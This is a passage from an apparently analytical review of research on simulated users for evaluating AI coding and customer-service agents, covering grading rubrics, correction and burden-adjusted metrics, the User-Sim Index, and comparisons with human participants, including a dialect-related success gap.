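The simulator then picks one of five actions: stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or ask the agent to check something external. By default it stays silent, in which case the agent gets a neutral instruction to continue and the user's recorded follow-up remains available for later. The simulator would therefore redirect the new agent to create a branch only if that agent had started editing without one.

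The timing of the interventions adapts to the new agent, while their order and the objectives come from the recording. Unlike a real developer, the simulator can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit files or see what an interface looks like on screen.

### Grading the code and counting the corrections

Tests alone would be a poor grader here. A test written around the recorded solution may reject a different solution that works, and it may miss a requirement that the user added halfway through. So a language model writes a rubric for each task, a list of goals with weights that add up to one. It may look at the recorded solution while doing so, but the goals have to describe behaviour. The rubric is then frozen. A second pass inspects each agent's final repository, marks every goal as met or unmet, and adds up the weights of the goals that were met:

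$$\text{score} = \sum_g w_g \, \mathbf{1}[g \text{ met}].$$

An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.85. For example, if three goals had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent that missed only the goal with the smallest weight would score 0.8 and fail.

Two agents can reach the same score with very different amounts of help, so Wu and colleagues also measure how much steering each agent needed. A language model tags every message from the simulated user. A *correction* states that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, and a *nudge* only implies doubt. New requests, neutral checks and approvals don't count. The measure is

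$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}},$$

so a session with two corrections and three nudges scores 2.6. The weight of 0.2 is a judgement call.

*Intent Coverage* evaluates the simulator instead of the agent. It breaks the original session into separate requests and checks how many of them the simulated user conveyed (recall) and how much of the simulated guidance stayed within the original user's scope (precision):

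$$\text{Intent Coverage} = 0.7 \times \text{recall} + 0.3 \times \text{precision}.$$

Recall gets more weight because leaving out a request changes the task.

### Stronger agents need fewer corrections

Wu and colleagues ran seven models twice on each of the 109 tasks, using the same software around each model:

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed in both runs | Mean score | User Correction | Minutes per task |
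|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 0.801 | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 0.763 | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 0.755 | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 0.735 | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 0.729 | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 0.679 | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 0.630 | 2.17 | 36.2 |

Wu and colleagues could extract a recorded solution for 93 tasks, and these solutions pass only about 78% of the time. Some rubrics require things that a final patch can't contain, such as an explanation to the user, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

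Across the seven models, the correlation between the share of runs passed and User Correction is −0.92. It should be negative, since a simulator that corrected good and bad agents equally often would be useless. But its strength depends heavily on the weakest model, MiniMax-2.7, and without that model it weakens to about −0.81. The four models from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.1 all need between 1.53 and 1.59 corrections, although their pass rates range from 52% to 58%. User Correction separates the best and worst of the seven models from the rest, but it can't rank the ones in between.

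Intent Coverage was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of the models and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that all the agents faced much the same user. The level of the scores is less reassuring, because recall was at most 0.74, so the simulator left out at least a quarter, by weight, of what the original users had asked for. Some of these omissions may be correct, since a user has no reason to ask for something the agent has already done, and Wu and colleagues explain GPT-5.5's lower score this way. But a simulator can then also raise its coverage by repeating requests that the new agent has made unnecessary.

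Finally, four annotators looked at pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and picked the one they thought was real. They made 312 judgements on 156 pairs and mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

### Modelling the reasons behind a message

A script of recorded messages runs out when the new agent does something that no message fits. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, therefore throw away the script and try to reconstruct why the user said each thing. Language-model agents read the whole session and then draft, review and revise an *intent model* with three parts:

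- An *intent* is an outcome or a piece of information that the user wanted.
- Its *criteria* define what the agent must do to satisfy it.
- Its *conditions* describe what led the user to raise it, or to give it up.

The `entire explain` session has four intents. The first is the patch, with two criteria: the help text appears for an argument without a flag, and the command otherwise behaves as before. The second is to put the changes on a new branch. The third is a review, which the user raises once the patch works. The fourth is the hint, which applies only if a review has suggested one.

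During a replay, every intent has a state. It is *blocked* until its conditions hold and then *open*, when the simulated user may bring it up. Once the user has mentioned it, it is *raised*. An intent is *dropped* when something makes it irrelevant, and *abandoned* when the agent has made no progress on any of its criteria for four turns. The simulator separately tracks which criteria the agent has met, and a met criterion can become unmet if later work breaks it.

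After each agent turn, the simulator takes three steps. In *assess*, a language model judges the agent's work against the criteria of the raised intents and any conditions that need judgement. In *update*, ordinary code changes the states to match. In *respond*, a language model chooses which open or unfinished intents to mention and writes the message, following a style profile that a program computed from the user's own messages. The profile covers features such as length, use of capital letters and how often the user writes "please".

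In one replay, the new agent's patch printed the help text even when the user supplied a flag. This didn't meet the second criterion, so the simulated user asked for the check to apply only without flags, a request that isn't in the recording. The agent fixed it, which unblocked the review. The simulated user then sent the original developer's review command, but the new agent couldn't run it and offered to review the changes itself. The simulated user agreed. The agent didn't suggest a hint in its review, so the fourth intent stayed blocked and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the same agent did suggest a hint in its review, and the simulated user requested it.

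Most sessions leave less room for this kind of reaction. The 89 sessions that Kim and colleagues used contain 491 intents. Of the 230 conditions on them, 137 only require that another intent be satisfied first, and a script can also represent that order.

The intent model is limited to what the recording contains. If the new agent fills the code with comments and the original user never reacted to comments, the simulated user ignores them. It treats everything the original user didn't object to as accepted, and it makes no new requests. It will therefore object when an agent repeats the old agent's mistakes, but it may miss some mistakes of entirely new kinds. This biases the evaluation towards agents unlike the recorded one, by an unknown amount.

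### An agent that does less can score more

Kim and colleagues combine the result and the effort in a single number. A language model writes a list of goals from the recording, a judge determines the percentage $s$ that the agent met, and the score is

$$\text{burden-adjusted success} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1},$$

where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request.

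In an invented example, the real user sent five messages. Agent A meets 80% of the goals, but the simulated user has to send seven messages. Agent B meets 70% of the goals after four messages.

- Agent A: 80 × 6/8 = 60
- Agent B: 70 × 6/5 = 84

Agent B wins clearly although it did less of the work. A user who can finish the remaining 30% in five minutes may well agree with that result, but one who needs the missing feature won't.

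The formula counts a one-word approval the same as a long correction, and it counts new requests that aren't the agent's fault. User Correction avoids the second problem by leaving requests out. Wu and colleagues report it next to the pass rate, so readers can decide for themselves how to weigh the two.

A single long session can noticeably change a model's average score. The longest of the 89 recordings has 27 user messages, including the opening. An agent that met every goal in that session with four messages after the opening would score 100 × 27/5 = 540. Kim and colleagues later rank models by their average over 58 tasks, to which that session would contribute 9.3 points, compared with 1.7 for a score of 100. The first and second models in their ranking are 3.6 points apart. Capping the ratio or using a median would make the ranking less dependent on a few long sessions.

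### Three tests on 89 sessions

Of the 89 sessions, 65 came from SWE-Together and 24 from a newer release of SWE-chat. Kim and colleagues compared their simulator with three others, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The first was SWE-Together's simulator. The second used the terse colleague from SWE-INTERACT, by Raghavendra and colleagues, but couldn't inspect the agent's files. The third was given only goals, with no persona. The second and third got their goals from SWE-WhatIf's intent models.

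The *replication* test stops a recorded session just before each of the user's replies and has the simulator write the reply. A language model then compares the simulated reply with the user's real one. In a harder version, the simulator writes three replies in a row. The *robustness* test repeats this after another model has paraphrased the messages and merged some of the user's turns.

*Adaptation* is harder to test because nobody knows what the user would have said to a different agent. Kim and colleagues partly got around this by using the recording to identify which actions the user objected to. They instructed one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. For example, if the user had complained that the agent committed all the changes without asking, one agent always did that and the other asked first. With a good simulated user, the second agent should have the higher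 burden-adjusted success.

| Simulator | Similarity, recorded sessions | Similarity, rewritten sessions | Win rate of the agent that avoids the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-INTERACT | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

None of the simulators is close to reproducing a real user. Similarity is scored from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 corresponds to a rating of three out of five. SWE-Together's simulator averages below 50 even though its prompt contains the user's actual later messages. SWE-WhatIf's lead on single replies comes almost entirely from style. For content alone, it scores 49.5 against 49.0 for SWE-Together.

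The two differ in adaptation. With SWE-WhatIf, the better-behaved agent won on 52 tasks and lost on 23, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001). With each of the other three simulators, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues compared each simulator with chance but didn't compare the simulators with one another, so the evidence that SWE-WhatIf adapts at all is stronger than the evidence for the size of its lead over the others. It is also unclear how high the win rate should be, because real users might have preferred the better-behaved agent in 70% of the sessions or in 95%.

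### Looking human and reacting correctly

To find out what went wrong in the replays, Kim and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of error. It agreed fairly well with one of the researchers (Cohen's kappa 0.65). These are the shares of replays with at least one such turn:

| Simulator | Asks too early | Asks for work the real user never wanted | Lets the agent carry on where the real user stepped in | Leaves out a request that still applies |
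|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-INTERACT | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

Passive turns appeared in 96.1% of the replays with SWE-Together's simulator. When the new agent acted differently from the recorded one, no scripted message fitted, and the simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to continue. Passive turns also include those that keep a session going after the real user had stopped. The set-up may explain part of the 96.1%, because it makes every simulator reply after every agent turn, whereas SWE-Together's simulator stays silent by default. But silence would also have left the agent uncorrected where the real user had intervened.

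SWE-WhatIf's simulator has the opposite weakness. In more than half of the replays, it asks for something the real user never requested, such as pasting the changes into the chat or running the tests again. It also makes requests too early far more often than SWE-Together's simulator does. Such a user makes the agent do extra work, and the additional messages lower the agent's burden-adjusted success.

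The simulator that annotators mistook for the real user 46% of the time also failed to object most often. These results are consistent because "OK, continue" is a normal thing for a human to write, and much of what this simulator sends derives from messages a human wrote. The annotators were choosing the session that looked real, which doesn't require checking whether each reply was justified by what the new agent had done. Passing as human is therefore weak evidence that a simulator adapts correctly, since a simulator could pass every time and still approve broken code.

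The simulator may not even pass. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna a similar test, with a real and a simulated version of each session. It identified the real user in about 98% of the comparisons with SWE-Together's simulator and about 75% with SWE-WhatIf's. GPT-6 Luna may have used clues from the agents, which also differed between the recording and the replay, but those clues were available for both simulators, so they can't easily explain the gap. Perhaps it detected the run of passive replies and the human annotators didn't, or the replays that the annotators saw contained fewer such replies.

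SWE-Together's own measures detected only six of the ten kinds of fault that Hengguang Zhou and colleagues planted in simulated users.

### Ranking five models

Kim and colleagues then used SWE-WhatIf to compare five newer models on 58 of the SWE-Together tasks, with one run per task. As a reference based on real users, they used the coding ranking from Agent Arena, a service where people bring their own work and get a randomly chosen model. Arena (2026), the company that runs the service, originally combined five signals into a score called net improvement, which estimates how much better sessions go with a given model than with an average one. The signals were whether users approve the result, whether they praise or complain, how the agent handles corrections, how it recovers from command-line errors, and whether it calls tools that don't exist.

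| Model | Goals met | Messages from the simulated user | Burden-adjusted success | Agent Arena, 8 October 2026 | SWE-Together, runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 6.4 | 81.6 | 17.0 | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 6.7 | 78.0 | 12.2 | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 6.3 | 77.2 | 10.7 | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 6.2 | 71.7 | 2.8 | 47.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 7.1 | 66.2 | 3.9 | 53.2% |

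Kendall's rank correlation with Agent Arena is 0.80 for SWE-WhatIf, 0.60 for SWE-Together, and 0.53 for DeepSWE, a benchmark with no user. Kim and colleagues suggest that their SWE-WhatIf ranking may better reflect how real users judge agents.

Five models are too few to support much of a conclusion. They form ten pairs, and SWE-WhatIf disagrees with Agent Arena on one of them while SWE-Together disagrees on two, so a single pair accounts for the difference between 0.80 and 0.60. As with the five invented agents earlier, chance alone would produce at least 0.80 about 4% of the time and at least 0.60 about 12% of the time.

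SWE-WhatIf ranks only one pair of models, GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3, differently from Agent Arena, because of its burden adjustment. Kimi K3 met slightly more goals but needed about one more message per task, so it ranked lower, as Agent A did in the invented example. Ranking the models by goals met alone would reproduce Agent Arena's order exactly. This is only weak evidence against the adjustment, since the two models' goal scores are less than one percentage point apart, but the agreement with Agent Arena is not evidence for the adjustment either.

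Agent Arena's scoring methods also change. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the signal for handling corrections had measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed it to give credit for getting things right the first time, so it now measures something close to user burden. On 12 October, Arena changed how it scores command-line errors, and it made another change to its method in November.

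The models' reasoning settings also affect the comparison. Kim and colleagues ran every model at "High", while the ranking they compared with had Opus 5.5 at High and the other four at "Max". In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Opus 5.5 at High scores 1,315, while Sonnet 5.5 scores 1,329 at Max and 1,244 at High. The order of the top two in the reference ranking therefore depends on the reasoning setting, which has nothing to do with simulated users.

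The ranking varied with the type of task. In 35 of the 58 tasks, no request depended on a particular situation arising during the work, and GPT-6 Sol came first with 86.3. In the other 23, where the user might react to a failed test or a suggestion from a review, it came fourth with 63.2, far behind Sonnet 5.5 (89.2) and Opus 5.5 (85.0). GPT-6 Sol also led when the opening request was detailed, while Opus 5.5 led when it was brief.

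With one run per task and groups this small, the exact rankings mean little. Sonnet scored 89.2 while meeting only 55.1% of goals, so much of that score came from the message ratio. But a benchmark with a single type of user would miss this pattern. If the pattern holds up, a team whose developers write long specifications should choose a different agent from a team whose developers start with one line and react to what they see.

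### Users who replayed their own sessions

The best agent may depend on the user, so Kim and colleagues had users compare agents on replays of their own sessions. They recruited 16 people who had recorded sessions with the coding agents Claude Code or Codex. Each participant supplied a session, which SWE-WhatIf used to build a simulated version of that person. The simulated user then worked with three agents for up to three turns each. Participants predicted how the named agents would rank, read the replays without knowing which agent was which, and then ranked the agents again.

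Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking of the three agents, and ten changed their first choice. These numbers are close to what chance would produce. Three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so if the second ranking were unrelated to the first, about 13 participants would change their ranking and about 11 would change their first choice. The participants' expectations may have been poor, and the replays corrected them. Or three turns may be too few to tell the agents apart, in which case the second ranking is mostly noise. Having the participants work with the agents themselves would help to decide between these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

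The participants still found the exercise useful. Fifteen said they had learned something about the agents, and 12 concluded that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough for their session. That conclusion calls for some caution because the agents worked in partly reconstructed copies of the projects, without network access or installed dependencies, which may have kept a stronger model from performing much better.

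These 16 people also judged whether the simulated user behaved like them, which no outside annotator could do. They fully recognised themselves in 49% of the replies and partly in another 38%, and said the remaining 13% were unlike them. Five found their simulated user too formal or wordy. Three complained that it kept insisting on something they would have let go, and one of them noted that it kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access.

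## How simulated users behave differently from real ones

Kim and colleagues asked 16 developers whether a simulation behaved like them. Two studies from early 2026 made a more direct comparison by replacing the simulated customer in τ-bench with a person who typed the customer's messages. The agent, the database and the pass-or-fail check stayed the same.

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 and typed a stop command when the task seemed finished. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 airline and retail tasks, which gave 495 sessions. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Four of these models were specially trained to imitate users or people in general.

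*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. About 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that people would write the way they normally do.

The participants in both studies were still playing a part. They had no stake in the refund and had to look up what their character wanted in a side panel. The studies therefore compare language models with people acting out the same script, rather than with real customers.

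### Longer, politer messages

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues sort user behaviour into four dimensions, each made up of simple counts:

- *Communication style* covers the length of messages, how much that length varies, politeness, bare acknowledgements such as "ok", and the use of long dashes.
- *Information pattern* covers how many order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers the user gives per message, how long the opening message is, and what share of all the user's words comes in the first two messages.
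- *Clarification* covers expressions of doubt and certainty, questions, and pushback such as "are you sure?"
- *Error reaction* covers emotional language, accusations, and changes of approach, for example "let's try my email instead".

GPT-4o, a common choice for the simulated customer, differs from people on all four. These are some of the larger gaps:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Similarity (0–100) |
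|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Punctuation also distinguishes language models from people. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% of people's messages.

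In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant types "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent can't find the account and asks again, so the participant tries a user ID with the same postcode. When the agent asks which order it was, the participant answers "I am not sure". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gives the name and postcode in a full sentence, adds that it unfortunately doesn't remember the order number, and later specifies PayPal for the refund. The participant needs eight messages, and GPT-4o needs three.

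People and models also react differently when the agent gets something wrong. In an airline task, the agent pulled up a booking that didn't match the trip. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice and refused to confirm. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, asked the agent to help find the right booking, and told it to add three bags to the wrong one in the meantime. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so the conversations don't show how common such exchanges are.

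Seshadri and colleagues, working with different participants, also found that simulated users are more polite than people. Their simulated user included a polite phrase in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked a question in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Nigerian participants asked questions in only 4.3% of their messages. Message length was similar, averaging 13.4 words for the simulated user and between 11 and 15 for people, depending on the group. But averages can miss the difference that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues found, since a person who alternates between "yes" and a long explanation can have the same average as a model that always writes one medium-length sentence.

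Simulated users are also more likely than people to request a complete plan at the start. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study, and found this difference in every task except choosing gifts. People more often worked step by step and changed their requests as they went along. The two groups used different mixes of assistants, which may account for some of the difference.

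This front-loading was milder in the customer-service tasks. On the subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into the first two messages, compared with 32% for people. Most of the 31 simulators are closest to people in information pattern and furthest from them in communication style. That is somewhat reassuring for evaluators, because a customer who gives the order number early affects the test more than one who says "thank you" too often.

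### The User-Sim Index

The similarity scores in the table are Dice coefficients. If a measure has the value $s$ for the simulator and $h$ for people, the score is the smaller value as a percentage of their average:

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{\min(s, h)}{(s + h)/2}.$$

Equal values score 100. A simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 67, and so does one that does it half as often. The score for each dimension, D1 to D4, is the average over its measures. The *User-Sim Index* then averages six numbers:

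$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big).$$

ECE, the calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated users and with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match the participants' answers.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. The realistic ceiling is 92.7, the score people get when the researchers compare the three groups of participants with one another.

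| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Calibration error | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
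| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 0.139 | 59.2 |

Stronger models don't reliably behave more like real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scores below the small Claude 3 Haiku (61.8). More capable models tend to score higher only within the GPT family. All the models in the study are now at least a generation old, but the pattern gives little reason to expect newer ones to behave more like people by default.

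Training models specifically to imitate users or people didn't help either. The four models trained this way score between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It also expressed certainty much more often than people did (in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0%) and doubt less often (3.0%, compared with 7.3%).

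Xuhui Zhou and colleagues repeated the test for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking barely changed. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which had been only 0.3 points apart, swapped places. The human sessions still came from the GPT-5.2 agent, so the result supports the simulators' ranking more than their exact scores.

The Dice score used in the index depends on ratios, so rare behaviour can affect it heavily. If people use accusatory language in 1% of their messages and a simulator never does, the simulator scores zero on that measure despite the small difference. The error-reaction dimension consists entirely of such word counts across all the user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made an error. For example, a customer who says "instead" because the shop is out of blue shirts counts as reacting to an error.

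The index also compares averages. Suppose half of all customers are always polite and the other half never are, while a simulated customer is polite in every second message. The simulated customer would match the average and score 100 on politeness, although no real customer behaves that way. So a low score is good evidence that a simulator differs from people, but a simulator with a high score could still have the uniformity that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues criticize.

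### Success rates with people and with simulators

The GPT-5.2 agent passed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It passed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never get seriously annoyed.

The agent succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, which is plausible because the models are small and one of them sometimes fails to stay in its role as the customer. A lower success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a simulated user is more realistic.

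Calibration error measures the mismatch in more detail. Both studies sort the tasks into groups by difficulty, take the gap between the two success rates in each group, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} w_b \,\big|\,\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\,\big|,$$

where $\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)$ and $\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)$ are the agent's success rates in group $b$ with simulated users and with people, and $w_b$ is the group's share of the total. As an invented example, take an agent that passes 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones with simulated users, but 60% and 50% with people. With equal numbers of both, the overall rates are 60% and 55%, only 5 points apart. The calibration error is (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

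The calibration error is therefore never smaller than the overall gap in success. Half of the 27 general-purpose simulators have an error of 12.3 points or less, so they inflate the agent's success by at most about 12 points. The 77.8% figure is the extreme case among 31 simulators, so not every simulated user should be expected to inflate success by 14 points.

The three groups of participants also differ from one another by 8.1 points on the same measure, because each group attempted each task only once and people vary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error is the same size, so on this measure it represents a group of people as well as another group would. However, its behaviour is among the worst of the simulators.

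The same pattern holds across the 27 general-purpose models, where the correlation between the average of the four behaviour scores and the calibration error is almost zero (0.03). The simulators that behave most like people don't have the smallest errors, although we would expect them to if unnatural behaviour were the main reason agents do better with simulated users. Most of the errors are close together and very noisy, so a modest relationship could still exist. But making a simulator terser and ruder won't necessarily make the agent's measured success rate more accurate.

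The participants' mistakes offer another explanation for the gap. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed sessions with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

In most of the failed sessions with people, the person caused the failure. Seshadri and colleagues see this as realistic, because real users are ambiguous, misunderstand things and do only part of what the agent asks. But a participant who skims the instructions and forgets the second item has made a mistake in playing the role. A real customer who wants to exchange two items might explain it badly, but probably won't forget one of them. To the extent that role-playing mistakes caused the failures, the results with people understate how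 well the agent would do with real customers, and the simulators inflate success by less than the figures suggest. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues removed sessions with poor role-playing, which should reduce the problem in their data but not eliminate it.

The choice of simulator can shift the score about as much as the switch to people. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured these success rates over three runs:

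| Simulated user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The range is almost 9 points. Its exact size is uncertain with only three runs per model, but Jain and Sandhu later found a range of 15 points among seven simulators. Published scores for different agents are therefore hard to compare unless the same model simulated the user.

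### The hardest tasks

Seshadri and colleagues also found that, on the hardest tasks, their agent did better with people than with simulated users, which seems to contradict the idea that simulated users are an "easy mode" for agents.

Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then chose 18 tasks, three from each level of success from zero to five successful runs. These runs also gave the simulated success rate for each level. American participants succeeded in 30.8% of sessions on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and in 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. The researchers concluded that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy.

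But five runs are very few. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs. Tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will therefore include some that it failed through bad luck, and it will do better on these the next time, whoever plays the user. This is regression to the mean, which Seshadri and colleagues don't discuss.

How much of the gap could it explain? Assume that the true success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then the tasks that pass $k$ out of five runs have an average true rate of

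$$\frac{k+1}{7}.$$

For tasks that failed every time, this figure is 14%, so chance would account for about half of the 30.8 points. For tasks that passed three times, it is 57%, so chance would account for hardly any of the drop from 60% to 39%. But each level contains only three tasks, so a single unusual task can change the average a lot.

Under the same assumption, this design would typically show a calibration error of about 11 points even if the agent succeeded exactly as often with simulated users as with people. The reported error for American participants is 15.1 points, so a large part of it probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. The 11-point estimate would be lower if the agent solved most tasks either nearly always or almost never.

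Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks five more times, and 11 moved to a different level. They took this as a sign that a task's difficulty depends on the simulator's manner. But if the true rates are evenly spread, chance would move about 11 tasks even with an identical prompt.

The remaining gap on the hardest tasks could be real. If GPT-4o misreads an instruction the same way every time, the agent will fail every time, while some people will read it correctly. A second set of five runs with the original prompt would help settle the question, if the first set were used only to sort the tasks by difficulty and the second alone counted as the simulated result.

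Xuhui Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they sort tasks by the average over all 31 simulators, with three runs each. One unlucky run hardly affects an average of more than 90 runs. However, they report calibration error as one figure per simulator, without the direction of the error, so it can't confirm or refute what Seshadri and colleagues say about hard tasks.

The two studies are easier to reconcile on overall success. In Seshadri and colleagues' set of 18 tasks, the agent's success rate was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with American participants, so simulated users made the agent look slightly better there too. The difference comes entirely from one group of Americans, since the agent succeeded as often with the other group as with simulated users.

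### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues recruited two groups in the United States: White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English, and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In the other three countries, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

| Age of American participants | Agent's success rate, Standard American English | Agent's success rate, AAVE | Calibration error in points, Standard American English | Calibration error in points, AAVE |
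|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of sessions with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of AAVE. In a regression controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English (p < 0.001). The gap in success rates widened with age, from 8 percentage points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22 members. The agent succeeded in 46.2% of sessions in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Calibration errors in the three countries were 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points, respectively.

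It isn't clear that dialect itself causes the gap. The two American groups also differ in race and in related factors that the regression doesn't control for. Their messages were about equally long (12.6 and 12.4 words) and polite. But in 39.0% of sessions with AAVE speakers, the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, compared with 25.2% of sessions with speakers of Standard American English. Sending the same agent the same messages written in both dialects would show whether the wording is responsible.

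Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated users represent AAVE and Indian English speakers worst, because the calibration errors are largest for those groups. For AAVE speakers, this mostly repeats the first finding. Every group is compared with the same simulated success rate of 50%, and the agent succeeds only 39.4% of the time for AAVE speakers, so their calibration error must be roughly 10 points or more. For the younger groups abroad, the errors are also too unstable to rank. When the researchers re-sorted the tasks after the less polite runs, the error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants and by 5.0 for young speakers of Standard American English, although the human sessions had not changed.

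The 11-point gap in success between groups of customers is still the more serious result for anyone who deploys an agent. It is larger than the gap between many competing agents, and a test with one default simulated customer can't reveal it.

### Simulated users who debug the code

A simulated customer can't help a shop's agent much because the agent has all the tools, but in software work, a simulated user may be as good a programmer as the agent.

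In the sessions that Hengguang Zhou and colleagues collected, one real user wanted a Windows program that draws a custom crosshair on the screen for the game *Rainbow Six Siege*. The user asked early on for a settings panel to avoid editing files. When the colours stopped adapting to the background, the user complained that "its just like not updating" and described what was on the screen, leaving the agent to work out the cause.

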